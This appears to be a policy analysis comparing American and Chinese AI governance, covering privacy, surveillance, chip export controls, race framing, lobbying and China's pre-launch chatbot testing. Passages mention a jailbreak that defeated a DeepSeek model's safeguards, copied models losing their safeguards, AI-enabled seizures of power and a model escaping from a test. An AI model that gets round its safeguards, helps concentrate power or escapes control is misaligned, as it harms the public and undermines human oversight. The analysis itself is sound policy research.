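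A second problem was that the planned sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Users had told characters posing as therapists about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company's privacy policy had said that it did not sell personal information for money. But 42 attorneys general objected that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

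In early December, Smirks and Pangs, a company formed weeks earlier, won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the deal as the sale of a working service rather than of data, and says under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. About 19 million American accounts would still transfer, including those of any children who lied about their age. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

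### Privacy

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that acquires personal data through a bankruptcy inherits the seller's duties and needs new consent to use the data for another purpose. China's 2026 rules on AI companions also require providers, with some exceptions, to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from chats.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate federal laws cover areas such as medical records, credit reports and data that websites collect from children under 13. About 20 states have broader laws. The federal medical privacy law covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not a chatbot that poses as a therapist. In the Character.AI case, the states had to rely on bankruptcy and consumer protection law, and persuaded the court to appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale.

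These differences help explain why Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on privacy between American and Chinese documents. Both governments worry about companies that collect too much data or leak it, but Chinese privacy law restricts companies far more than it restricts the state. Government bodies must also follow China's 2021 privacy law, but they can handle people's data without telling them when notice would interfere with official duties, and no independent regulator oversees the police.

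Two events in July 2022 illustrate the difference. China's Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for illegally collecting data. News also spread that a hacker was offering what appeared to be Shanghai police records on a billion people. The authorities did not publicly acknowledge a leak, and censors restricted discussion of it.

Americans have long regarded their own government as a threat to privacy, partly because of the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. A shared US-Chinese promise to "protect personal data" could therefore cover companies in both countries without limiting government surveillance, which worries American civil liberties groups most.

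US federal documents often mention privacy, but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law, partly because members disagree over whether it should override state laws and whether it should let individuals sue.

### State surveillance

AI makes surveillance cheaper by reducing the labor it requires. Police officers once had to look through recordings from thousands of cameras themselves, but facial recognition can search them for one person in seconds. Software can also combine camera images with phone and travel records to flag people for investigation.

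China has used such systems for repression. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined an app that police in Xinjiang used during the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app flagged behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman later found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress further protests. Nobody knows how much of the repression in Xinjiang depended on AI rather than on checkpoints, informers and police.

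Chinese citizens can criticise companies' surveillance fairly openly. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its demand for face scans and partly won in 2020. National rules in force since June 2025 bar businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would work.

Criticism of the state is much riskier. In 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared a proposed national internet ID to the health codes the government had used to track people during the pandemic. Her post disappeared, and the platform Weibo blocked her from posting. The absence of such criticism from Chinese policy documents is therefore poor evidence of what people think, especially since surveillance was the most common choice for top AI risk among the students Corvino and Li surveyed.

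American politicians often discuss AI surveillance as a Chinese export or a way for Beijing to spy on Americans. A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and three other adversaries. It does not stop American agencies from buying similar data, including some they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The House passed a bill that year to close this loophole, but the Senate did not.

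Americans also see surveillance as a domestic problem. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition. In early 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance. The laws Congress has passed treat surveillance as a Chinese problem more than the wider debate does.

### Concentration of power

Surveillance is one way AI could help a few people gain control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described another in 2025. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and coups often fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of the work of soldiers and officials, a president, a general or the head of an AI company would need far fewer willing helpers.

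No one has carried out such a coup, so estimates of the danger, such as those in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, are only opinions. Comparing them with the few federal documents that mention concentrated power suggests that the US government neglects the danger, although elections and the courts already provide some protection.

The Chinese state has been willing to confront concentrated power in companies. In 2021, it fined the technology group Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. But officials and scholars can hardly ask in public whether AI gives the Party too much power when the Party's leadership is written into the constitution. Many Americans worry more about the Chinese government's use of AI than about a seizure of power at home, which may be one reason there are so few federal documents on the subject.

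### Whether governments ignore present harms

The table compares binding rules on catastrophic risks with those on everyday harms, leaving out rules for the armed forces. If lawmakers cared mainly about catastrophe, there should be more rules on catastrophic risks.

| Hazard | Binding rules in China | Binding rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | National labelling rules | Federal law against intimate deepfakes (2025); many state laws |
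| Chatbots and children | National rules (2026) | 16 laws in 15 states |
| Privacy | General national law | Federal laws for some sectors; general laws in about 20 states |
| Police surveillance | Few effective limits | Constitutional limits; some local bans on facial recognition |
| Job losses | General labour law | General layoff-notice law |
| Concentrated power | Competition law for companies | Competition law and constitutional checks, with little on AI |
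| AI-assisted weapons and loss of control | General duties, with details mostly in guidance | Detailed duties in California and New York |

The pattern is nearly the opposite of what the critics claim. Fifteen American states have chatbot laws, but only two have detailed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. China's rules on AI companions are binding, while its most specific warnings about loss of control are still advisory. Thorbecke's complaint about federal inaction is also partly out of date, since Congress has made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent.

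A count of laws gives Maine's disclosure rule the same weight as a law that imposes a dozen duties. It also leaves out the size of penalties, such as the fines of up to $1 million per violation that California can impose on frontier developers under its catastrophic-risk law. And it misses what the federal government has done about dangerous models without passing any law, most forcefully when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. The count shows that lawmakers have not ignored present harms, but not which risks get the most money or official time.

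The critics have a stronger case on jobs and concentrated power, for which neither country has many AI-specific rules, but fear of catastrophe is probably not the main reason for that gap. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that jobs and children mobilised people most, yet only children got a wave of new laws. Cases of harm to children have identifiable victims and a company to sue, and requiring a chatbot to show a reminder every three hours costs that company little. Even Trump's executive order against state AI laws exempts child safety, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). Protecting jobs, however, may mean asking employers to give up some of the savings for which they bought AI.

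## How competition with China sets priorities in Washington

In January 2025, two Axios journalists summarized private conversations with senior officials of the outgoing Biden administration. They wrote that the officials had worried about misinformation, job losses and the ethics of AI, but had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). This is the journalists' paraphrase, and the same administration issued a broad order on AI safety. Still, it suggests that officials ranked losing to China above the other risks.

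### How race framing works

American officials usually start to see a technology race with China when they read a Chinese plan as a bid for dominance. They then treat falling behind as the main danger, and anything that slows American companies, including safety rules, seems to add to it. They still pay attention to other risks if those could help China win, but they rarely see an accident in an American laboratory that way.

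Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, argue that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. They compared what the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek, whose R1 model nearly matched American ones in January 2025 with much less computing power. American limits on chip sales, for example, led Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to design a weaker chip for China called the H800. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, and a House committee took its success as a sign that the controls were leaking. If DeepSeek had failed, supporters could have said that the controls were working, so its success is weak evidence for the controls, though they may still be a good idea.

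### From China's 2017 plan to American chip controls

American fears of losing an AI race date mainly from July 2017, when China's State Council published its national AI plan. The plan called on China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI and to lead the world by 2030, and American commentators immediately focused on that ambition. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that the plan also named China's lack of high-end chips as a weakness. In 2022, American policy targeted that weakness.

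Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an advisory body, chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

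In October 2022, the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) note that the rules covered American chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world, which left China few other suppliers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible".

The idea behind the chip controls came from researchers who proposed limiting access to computing power so that nobody, including terrorists, could misuse advanced AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that this general concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Chip controls on China do nothing about the risk from a careless American company, which can buy as many chips as it can afford.

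The language of a race then spread through both parties. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). After DeepSeek released R1, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, spoke of a "Sputnik moment". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance".

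### One premise, opposite policies

Officials who agreed that America must beat China in AI had different ideas of what winning meant. Many in the Biden administration believed that AGI might come soon, improve itself rapidly and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage over all others. If they were right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and denying a rival chips would make sense even at a high cost to American companies.

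Several of Trump's advisers reject that forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, selling chips abroad helps America win because customers who build on American hardware tend to stay with it, and regulation at home is a handicap. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that poorly explained export controls have led other countries to favour local suppliers, even ones that are not yet ready.

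Export policy has moved back and forth between these two ideas.

| Date | Change | Chinese access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| 2023–2024 | Lower performance limits, more equipment and many more companies covered | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing rule to stop China from obtaining chips through other countries | Tighter |
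| April 2025 | Block on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the worldwide licensing rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with a share of the revenue for the US government | Looser |
| December 2025 | Sales of the much stronger H200 allowed to approved customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chip sales to five more countries | Tighter |

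The December 2025 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. As of May, the sellers had not delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

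The Commerce Department's latest tightening of the chip rules closed a large gap. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The change came during a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. American officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it.

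For a while, though, Washington seems to have put a fragile trade truce with Beijing ahead of competition. Asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that it may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

How much time the controls can buy depends on how quickly a rival learns to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a laboratory has 1/k of its competitor's computing power, and its methods become g times as efficient every year. The number of years it needs to reach the competitor's present level is then:

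t = ln k ÷ ln g

A laboratory with a tenth of a rival's computing power would need about two years to match the rival's current models if methods improved threefold a year. These figures are only illustrative, but the gap between the best American and Chinese models seems to be several months. It may be shorter than in the illustration because Chinese laboratories have more computing power than US export controls were meant to allow, or because they save time by learning from American models.

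Critics say the short gap proves that the controls have failed. Ryan Hass, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, argues that the controls have not throttled China's progress and have accelerated its drive for self-reliance, though he accepts that the drive began earlier. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, describes a very large model that a Chinese food delivery company trained entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, which may have kept them from catching up completely.

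### What the industry's lobbying shows

AI companies have promoted the race with China for years. Much of the evidence for this comes from *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Lu also wrote an article based on the paper for Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits.

Technology executives were invoking competition with China before ChatGPT was released. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, at a Senate hearing on Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese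 competitors.

Defence contractors also cited competition with China to win business. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

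Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, used competition with China as an argument against it. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Competition with China was one of several arguments against the bill, and it didn't prevent regulation for long. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the state's current law on catastrophic risk.

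OpenAI's March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Building data centres faster has an obvious connection to international competition, but looser copyright limits would also save OpenAI a great deal of money regardless of competition with China.

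In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two political funds of its own and pays for the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the AI race with China.

Transformer declares an interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. The foundation supports work on catastrophic AI risk, so it may welcome evidence that opponents of safety rules act out of self-interest. But Lu also criticises the foundation's own side. Open Philanthropy paid for research centres that helped shape Biden's chip controls, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million.

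Evidence that the lobbying changed anyone's mind is weaker. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favoured regulation start to talk about beating the Chinese. The same article quotes Hashim, a journalist, as saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works", but this is not independent support for the paper he co-wrote. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, provides somewhat better evidence. It found that industry witnesses linked American values to lightly regulated AI and that several senators then made the same link, though they may have believed it already.

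Anthropic cited China to argue for strict chip controls, and Nvidia cited it to argue against them. Because both sides cited China, concern about it cannot by itself explain which policy won.

For years, company leaders had told Washington that it could not afford to slow down, but by September 2026 the argument no longer depended on them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump answered that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

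### Whether China is racing to general AI

The stronger versions of race framing assume that China is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called this a fiction promoted almost exclusively in the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

China's official plans largely support him. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It covers the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and aims for more than 90% use of AI devices and agents by 2030. On AGI, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide usefulness more than a machine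 that surpasses humans.

Graylin estimates that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI, at least 12 times China's $50 billion to $80 billion. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

The heads of three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), have all said they want to build AGI. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American outlook, but even one could matter if it succeeded. The best Chinese models are only months behind, though a company can stay that close without trying to be first, since it is cheaper to use methods that others have already found. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes open models consistently catching up with the leading ones within months.

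The official documents are also inconclusive. A government with too few chips might play down a goal it cannot yet reach, in which case China's restraint would partly result from the controls. A secret programme would not appear in a public plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Xi told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", which suggests that China is not content to come second.

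There is good evidence of intense competition, but little that Beijing is running a national race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence, though they fear that an American sprint could change that. The difference between competition and a race to AGI matters for policy because a country can compete in chips and software without assuming that every safety rule helps its rival.

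### The case for worrying about China

The United States has reasons to fear Chinese AI even if nobody is racing to build AGI. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings expects AI to help armed forces with intelligence, battle management and drone swarm coordination by about 2030. China might one day attack Taiwan or Guam with a barrage of missiles and drones at least ten times as heavy as Iran's 2024 attack on Israel. Human commanders could not assign interceptors to so many targets in time, so the side with better AI would have a real advantage.

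Triolo objects that the companies behind China's leading models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. But according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues cite, the approved H200 buyers and server assemblers included companies with ties to suppliers of China's armed forces. These ties don't show that the chips would have ended up in weapons, but an exporter can't easily check.

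Espionage is another real concern, as shown by the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is common and often legal, but American companies' terms forbid using it to build competing products.

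Copying AI models is mainly a commercial problem, but it also creates a safety problem because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Copying also weakens the case for racing, since an American company that moves faster may give its competitors something better to copy.

The best safety argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be first. Amodei combines competition and safety in this way. He wants to keep the chip restrictions, and he also says that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". The argument only works if the leading country is willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and Trump's answer in September suggests that he prefers to keep all of it.

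### Chinese apps and models as hazards

American officials treat some Chinese software as dangerous in itself. In 2024, Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Lawmakers feared that Beijing could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. A group of mostly non-Chinese investors has since taken control of the American business. After DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, Texas, New York and several other states barred it from government devices.

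These bans make more sense for apps than for models. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. An American company that runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to China, but it still has to worry about political bias, hidden flaws and weak safeguards in the model.

In September 2025, the US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The centre looked for these narratives because the AI Action Plan required it to check Chinese models for them. The weak safeguards would be a danger whichever country the model came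 from. The models tested are now more than a year old.

Influence operations are a related fear. Diana Fu, also writing for Brookings, describes AI-made images that blamed an American weapon for the 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, and faked videos of politicians Beijing dislikes. She considers China's use of AI in American elections quite restrained compared with Russia's. There seems to be no public estimate of the harm Chinese apps and models do to Americans, so nobody can say whether these products get too much attention overall.

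### What the race pushes aside

China regulates AI more than the United States does, and Graylin argues that this has not slowed it much. He says Chinese regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release. China's example shows that a country can impose binding rules and stay close to the frontier, although supporters of the race often assume that any American rule gives China an advantage. The comparison has limits, because making a chatbot avoid political subjects is probably easier than delaying a powerful model until it is safe.

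Whether a slowdown would be worth the risk depends on how bad an accident would be compared with a Chinese lead. A six-month delay might, for example, cut the chance of a disastrous accident by three percentage points but raise the chance of China getting ahead by ten. The delay would then be worthwhile only if the accident would be more than 3.3 times as bad as a Chinese lead. If China is not racing, the delay might raise its chance of getting ahead by only two points, and would be worthwhile if the accident would be more than two-thirds as bad as a Chinese lead. People who fear accidents equally can therefore disagree about safety rules because they disagree about China's intentions.

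People who see AI development as a race tend to overlook the risk of an accident. Rendall and colleagues argue that only one country can win a race to superintelligence, while both would suffer if they lost control of it or if the fear of falling behind led to war. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that moving fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country, because the technology it is racing to build may be dangerous.

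The framing also makes it harder to work on shared risks. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI cooperation with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

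Washington sometimes acts on safety even while it treats AI as a race with China. The Biden administration restricted chip exports, issued its AI safety order and agreed with Xi that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, all while trying to stay ahead of China. In June 2026, the Trump administration acted on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models despite its dislike of regulation, but it did so by using export controls to keep the models from foreigners. Export-control law would have been much harder to apply to a model whose only danger was that it might escape from an American laboratory.

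Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought practical precautions could more than halve the chance that competitive pressure itself causes a catastrophe. Many federal documents mention this risk, but few set out clear measures against it. The experts' estimate covers competition between companies as well as countries. Even so, Washington seems to talk a lot about the danger of competition and do too little about it.

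## How political control and distrust of the United States set priorities in Beijing

Fear of losing to a rival drives much of American AI policy, but in Beijing the Communist Party's concern for its own rule matters at least as much. Xi Jinping's national security doctrine, which dates from 2014, covers everything from food to outer space, but its foundation is political security, above all the Party's hold on power. At the 2023 panel, Zhao said that this emphasis leads China to treat issues that have little to do with security as security threats.

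Chatbots are harder for China to censor than social media. Censors can delete a post after someone publishes it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private. Regulators therefore do much of their checking before launch.

### What a chatbot must pass before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to clean its training data, block forbidden subjects and test the model's answers. The standards committee TC260 set numerical thresholds for these duties in its 2024 requirements, which later developed into the national standard GB/T 45654. The table shows the main ones.

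| Step | What the company does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Samples each source before and after collecting from it | Drops the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Checking data | Staff read a random sample, and software scans a larger one | Staff accept at least 96% of 4,000 items; software accepts at least 98% of a tenth of the data |
| Blocking words | Keeps a list of forbidden keywords | At least 10,000 keywords |
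| Testing answers | Asks at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Testing refusals | Asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Testing for excessive caution | Asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer | The model refuses at most 5% |

The keyword list covers 17 of the 31 risks. Eight are kinds of forbidden content, which include terrorism and pornography as well as political speech, and nine are kinds of discrimination. TC260 recommends at least 200 keywords for each kind of forbidden content and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

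The last test in the table prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss politics in an acceptable way, which is harder than avoiding it.

The company then sends its self-assessment, keyword list and test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials test the model with their own questions before the national office decides whether to register it. A business that builds an app on a registered model goes through a lighter procedure.

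These checks apply to services for the public in mainland China. The 2023 Interim Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so a model meant only for foreign users can avoid the review. Officials also have more reason to worry about political speech at home than about misuse abroad. If a popular chatbot mocks Xi or describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the official responsible will probably hear about it within hours and may lose their job. The same official might never learn that a criminal abroad had used a Chinese model to write malicious code.

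### Whether political speech gets too much weight

None of the standard's 31 risks clearly covers weapons or AI that escapes human control. This gap supports the argument that China gives political speech too much weight. Engineers who compile 10,000 keywords have less time to test whether a model could help someone make a virus, especially at small companies with few safety staff.

A firm verdict would need an estimate of the harm from political speech, and nobody seems to have published one. It would also depend on whose harm counts. For a user who wants to know what happened in 1989, the censorship is itself the harm. Chinese leaders, who often cite the collapse of the Soviet Union, would reply that losing control of public opinion could lead to disorder far worse than a cyberattack. That claim is hard to test, and the leaders have an interest in making it.

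A better defence of the system is that regulators could use it for graver risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that numerical thresholds and compulsory testing before release are a foundation for rules on catastrophic risks. The paper compares its proposals to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. Xi gave such ideas some political support in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

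The Shanghai AI Lab's voluntary framework shows what an extra test might look like. One of its red lines is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire, and the lab checks for this with two existing question sets, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Regulators could add a maximum score on such a test to the national standard, which already sets a minimum refusal rate.

They could not simply reuse the old thresholds, though. A model that answers 5% of the questions it should refuse still passes. If each question has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who asks 50 of them will get at least one answer with a probability of:

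1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A single slip on a question about weapons could be enough to do serious harm, while one on a political question produces only an embarrassing answer. Regulators would also have to cover models that companies release only abroad or as downloadable weights. The reply is right that the state has the legal power to stop a release, which Washington has had to improvise through export controls, but it is too optimistic if it implies that adding a few categories to the list would be enough.

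### Drexel's argument about concealed disasters

Drexel told the 2023 panel that every AI risk is "significantly more acute in China". In his account, officials cover up disasters, so people forget them and, as opinion polls show, stay optimistic about technology. Leaders set huge national targets that reward speed. Local officials who report bad news suffer for it, so a small accident can grow into a catastrophe before anyone steps in.

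Drexel also repeated a friend's story about a machine learning professor at Tsinghua University who compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted China to be "the first to detonate". This is a single second-hand remark, and American executives make similar comparisons. Drexel's historical examples are more useful, but he described several of them imprecisely.

| Example | Drexel's version | What the record supports |
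|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | At least 200,000 deaths from radiation from tests in the 1990s | China's tests in the open air ran from 1964 to 1980. The figure resembles an estimate by the Japanese physicist Jun Takada, who had to model the fallout because he could not take measurements in Xinjiang |
| HIV from blood selling in the 1990s | At least a million infections | Some activists give figures that high. A 2005 estimate by China's health ministry and UN agencies counted about 69,000 living blood sellers and recipients with HIV |
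| Great Leap Forward | A drive to overtake the West in steel caused history's largest famine | Tens of millions died. The steel drive took farmers from their fields, but the state also seized grain on the basis of inflated harvest reports |
| SARS and COVID-19 | The second cover-up went almost exactly like the first | Officials hid information both times. They took about five months to admit the scale of SARS, and about seven weeks to confirm that COVID-19 spread between people |
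| Biotechnology plan | China aims to lead the world by 2035 | The 2022 plan aims for a place among the leading countries |

The corrections change Drexel's numbers more than his argument. During the famine, local officials inflated their harvest reports to please their superiors, who then took grain that people needed to survive. This is the failure Drexel describes, so the famine supports his argument better than his own account of it does. He was also right that leaders of Henan, the province at the centre of the HIV epidemic, later rose to the top of the Party.

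Drexel also mentioned the 2008 milk scandal, which fits his account. In early August, the dairy company Sanlu told local officials that its baby formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical. The public did not find out until September, after the Beijing Olympics. By the official count, six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument that famines do not happen in working democracies because a free press and an opposition force the government to act.

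But Drexel chose only disasters that fit the argument. Democracies hide accidents too. American officials told people who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada that the fallout was harmless, and Congress did not set up compensation until 1990. China's leaders may also still know about a disaster that is hidden from the public, because journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write confidential reports for officials about problems that newspapers cannot cover.

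Another of Drexel's examples partly contradicts him. In 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage, which looked like a cover-up, and people reacted furiously online. The government then held an inquiry, blamed badly designed signals and poor management, and punished dozens of officials. It also cut the speed of its fastest trains from 350 to 300 kilometres per hour.

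### Early rules and quick reactions

China regulated AI early, which suggests that its leaders do not generally underrate technological accidents. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on deepfakes in January 2023 and the Interim Measures on generative AI in August 2023, all before the European Union adopted its AI Act. China also requires public chatbots to get approval before launch, which is stricter than any general American rule.

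Regulators have reacted quickly to physical accidents as well. In March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi electric car crashed seconds after its driver-assistance software returned control to the driver. Within weeks, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such software as autonomous driving and tightened control of software updates. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, China stopped approving new nuclear plants for about a year and a half.

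In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke point to other signs of caution. The State Council began work on a general AI law in 2023, and a major Party reform plan in 2024 called for a system to oversee AI security. They also write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence is close.

Leaders who think such systems are far off may feel less pressure to race, but they have less reason to prepare for losing control of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe China's main aim as economic growth through wider use of AI. This aim has already softened some rules. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version calls for effective steps to improve it.

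China has also tried to make officials and companies report bad news. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and other operators within four hours. Those who conceal an incident face heavier penalties. These deadlines are shorter than the 72 hours that New York gives AI developers. But the reports go to the authorities rather than the public, so other companies cannot learn from them. A manager may also still conceal an incident, hoping nobody will notice.

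Drexel's argument is therefore more convincing about how an accident would unfold in China than about whether the state takes technology risks seriously. Many of the early AI rules protect the Party, and its leaders don't need an accident to persuade them that such rules matter. A model that quietly escaped from a test would be a harder case, because the company's staff would have to report a failure that embarrassed everyone above them. Even so, his claim about every AI risk goes too far, because no public estimate compares the chance of an AI accident in China and the United States, and the break-in at Hugging Face started at an American company.

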